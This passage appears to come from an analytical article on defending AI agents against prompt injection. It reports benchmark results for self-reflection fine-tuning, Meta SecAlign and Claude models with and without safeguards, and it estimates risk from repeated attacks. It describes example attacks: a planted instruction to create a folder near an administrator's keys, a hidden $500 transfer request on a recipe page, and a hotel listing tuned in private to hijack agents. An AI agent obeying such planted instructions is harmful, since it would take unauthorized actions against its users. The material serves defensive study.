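The training raises the probability of the explanation given the history, and of the correct action given the history and the explanation. Hu and colleagues trained WebCoT with the same kind of objective, so the two methods differ mainly in their training examples.

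In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to save an article and check that it is in the list of downloaded files. The list contains a planted instruction to create a folder in the directory that holds the administrator's login keys. The agent's three proposals are to create the folder, to ask the user whether to create it, and to describe creating it as a remaining requirement. According to the explanation, the agent should do none of these and simply report that it has saved the article.

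Rejecting the question to the user seems right here, because it presented the attacker's instruction as a legitimate part of the task. But a web agent should be able to warn the user that a page contains an attack.

The full training set has 3,698 trajectories based on 402 user tasks. Hotel booking is the largest category, with 155 tasks, although the agent makes these bookings through software tools rather than web pages.

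### How well the training worked

Wang and colleagues tested the agents on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They compared their Llama agent with Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to follow the user's instructions over planted ones.

| Model | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
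| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.84% | 23.08% | 7.59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 23.71% | 19.07% | 0.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reflection training | 37.11% | 29.08% | 1.26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.82% | 50.47% | 16.97% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-reflection training | 51.55% | 46.68% | 1.05% |

The training made both models much harder to attack, but its effect on ordinary tasks was mixed. The scores without attacks are consistent with a set of 97 tasks, which would mean that Llama solved nine more after training and Qwen nine fewer. The paper's claim that the method preserves task performance is therefore too strong for Qwen.

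After training, Llama also completed fewer of the travel tasks under attack (7.14%, down from 12.86%), although none of the attacks succeeded.

Because these results come from one standard attack, Wang and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on InjecAgent, a set of short tool-use tasks. In this test, a second model learned to write better attacks using feedback from its target. In one case, the user only wanted to open a blueberry scone recipe, but the page contained a request to transfer $500. The ordinary Llama model rejected the original request but followed the improved version, while the trained model rejected both.

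After 20 rounds of attacker training, attacks succeeded 98.5% of the time against ordinary Llama, 69.5% against Meta SecAlign and 17.5% against Llama with self-reflection training. For Qwen, self-reflection training reduced the rate from 59.5% to 17.0%. The rate for Llama with self-reflection training had reached 26.5% in an earlier round, and the peak for Qwen came in round 19, so a longer or different attack might do better.

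Comparing actions appears to be the important part of the training. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on correct actions without explanations, the adaptive attack succeeded 60.0% of the time, about as often as against the untrained model. When they added explanations that identified the attack but didn't discuss the agent's bad proposals, the adaptive attack succeeded 65.0% of the time. The test had only 100 cases, but the gap between these figures and 17.0% is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of cases.

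The agent also has to write out its reasoning at run time for the defence to work. With reasoning turned off, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 1.05% to 14.33%. Giving the untrained Qwen model the same instructions to look for attacks reduced the success rate against it only from 16.97% to 14.75%.

However, the trained Qwen model used fewer reasoning tokens per response, averaging 370 compared with 452 before training. The content of its reasoning mattered more than the length in this experiment.

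Such training might teach the agent to ignore every instruction outside the user's request, including legitimate ones, such as a booking site's requirement to confirm a code or accept the terms before continuing. Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDyn, where tasks require the agent to follow some legitimate instructions from third parties. Attack success against Llama fell from 9.82% to 1.96%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 11.67% to 10.00%, a difference of one task out of 60. This is encouraging, but a model that completes only six or seven of 60 tasks provides little evidence about how the training would affect a capable agent's performance on ordinary tasks.

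All three benchmarks test agents that call tools and read the text those tools return. None of them tests whether an agent can click through a live website, read screenshots or choose between two similar checkboxes. Wang and colleagues leave web agents for future work.

### Resisting an attack is different from recovering

Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning and WebCoT both train a model on written reasoning about bad actions, but they teach different skills:

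| | WebCoT's rollback examples | Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the problem | A wrong action chosen by a model | An instruction planted in a tool's output |
| Does the bad action happen in the example? | Yes | No, the explanation only discusses it |
| What the model learns to do next | Go back to the previous page | Continue with the user's task |

Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning compares actions before the agent takes one, so it is closer to branching than to reflection on past steps. It teaches the agent to avoid clicking hostile links, but not how to respond after clicking one.

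This is speculative, but the skills of responding to errors and resisting prompt injection might conflict. An agent that has learned to respond to signs of error could be easier to fool with a planted message saying that its last step failed and it should start again on another site, while an agent that has learned to distrust messages in a page might ignore a genuine warning that the dates it entered are wrong.

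Neither study measures both effects in one web agent. Hu and colleagues tested WebCoT only on ordinary tasks, and Wang and colleagues didn't test recovery from the agent's own mistakes. A direct test would train three versions of the same web agent, one on each set of examples and one on both. Researchers could then give each version a task where a wrong filter is already on and another where a hotel listing contains planted instructions, and measure how often it corrected the filter and how often it resisted the instructions.

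### What developers report for current models

Developers have run their own tests on much stronger models, including in browsers. Anthropic published detailed results in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The company has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The browser test used 129 environments that the models hadn't seen in training. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic selected environments where the agent was certain to see them. Each attack had ten attempts, and a program checked whether it succeeded. The models ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, first with its safeguards off and then with "auto mode" on. Auto mode scans incoming content for planted instructions and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions.

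| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |

All these models used extended thinking. The safeguards made a larger difference than the choice of model, reducing the number of vulnerable environments for Mythos 5 from 71 to zero. Even with no successful attacks, the true share of vulnerable environments could still be about 2% if the 129 environments were a random sample of possible attacks.

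Anthropic also tested three of the models without extended thinking. The next table shows successful attempts without safeguards, including tests on coding and on operating a computer through its screen.

| Model | Browser, with and without thinking | Coding, with and without thinking | Computer use, with and without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70%, 4.30% | 0.56%, 0.41% | 0.54%, 0.39% |
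| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 17.8% | 7.03%, 17.44% | 7.14%, 6.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93%, 1.01% | 0.31%, 0.29% | 2.25%, 6.04% |

Thinking had no consistent effect in these tests. It cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than half in coding but nearly doubled them in the browser. For Opus 5, the differences were small everywhere. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that longer reasoning protects a model. One possible explanation is that skilled attackers write text that gives the model a plausible reason to comply, whereas the instruction to output "COMPROMISED" gave it no such reason.

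Results from other developers are difficult to compare with these. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show how often attacks succeed. OpenAI gave the older GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. VentureBeat warns against comparing that score with Anthropic's 31.5%, because OpenAI used known attacks while Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model.

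A shared test by the security firm Gray Swan and its partners, including the UK and US government AI institutes, allows a closer comparison. It covers coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic reports that a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic ran its own models without safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include safeguards.

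### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can usually try more than once, and the risk grows with each attempt, just as it does with each hostile page. If each attempt has a 3.70% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 31% chance of succeeding at least once. The next table compares estimates of this kind with published results. Of the Claude models, only Opus 4.5 had added safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had some.

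| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 8.5% | 31% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 63% | 98% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's shared test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's shared test | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
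| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes them as applying to the model's safeguards. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat.

Repeated attempts help the attacker a great deal, but less than they would if each attempt were independent, because successes cluster in a few environments. The 3.70% attack success rate against Opus 5 corresponds to about 48 successful attempts, all in 11 of the 129 environments. In those 11, the attack worked more than 40% of the time. The average therefore overstates the danger of a typical attack and greatly understates the danger of the best ones.

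Anthropic says its test deliberately favours the attacker, because real attackers don't know exactly which system they face and risk detection if they keep trying. But a dishonest hotel owner could open an account with a popular agent, test different descriptions in private and publish only the one that works. Even if the attack succeeded on only 0.2% of visits to the listing, 10,000 visits would lead to about 20 hijacked agents.

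Recovery methods can give an attack more chances to succeed within one task. If a listing contains an injection that works 40% of the time and the agent reads it afresh on each of three tries, the attack has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the tries are independent. One success is enough if it leads to a payment. ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* quotes OpenAI as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved", which is a good reason to check consequential actions separately even when the model resists nearly every attack.
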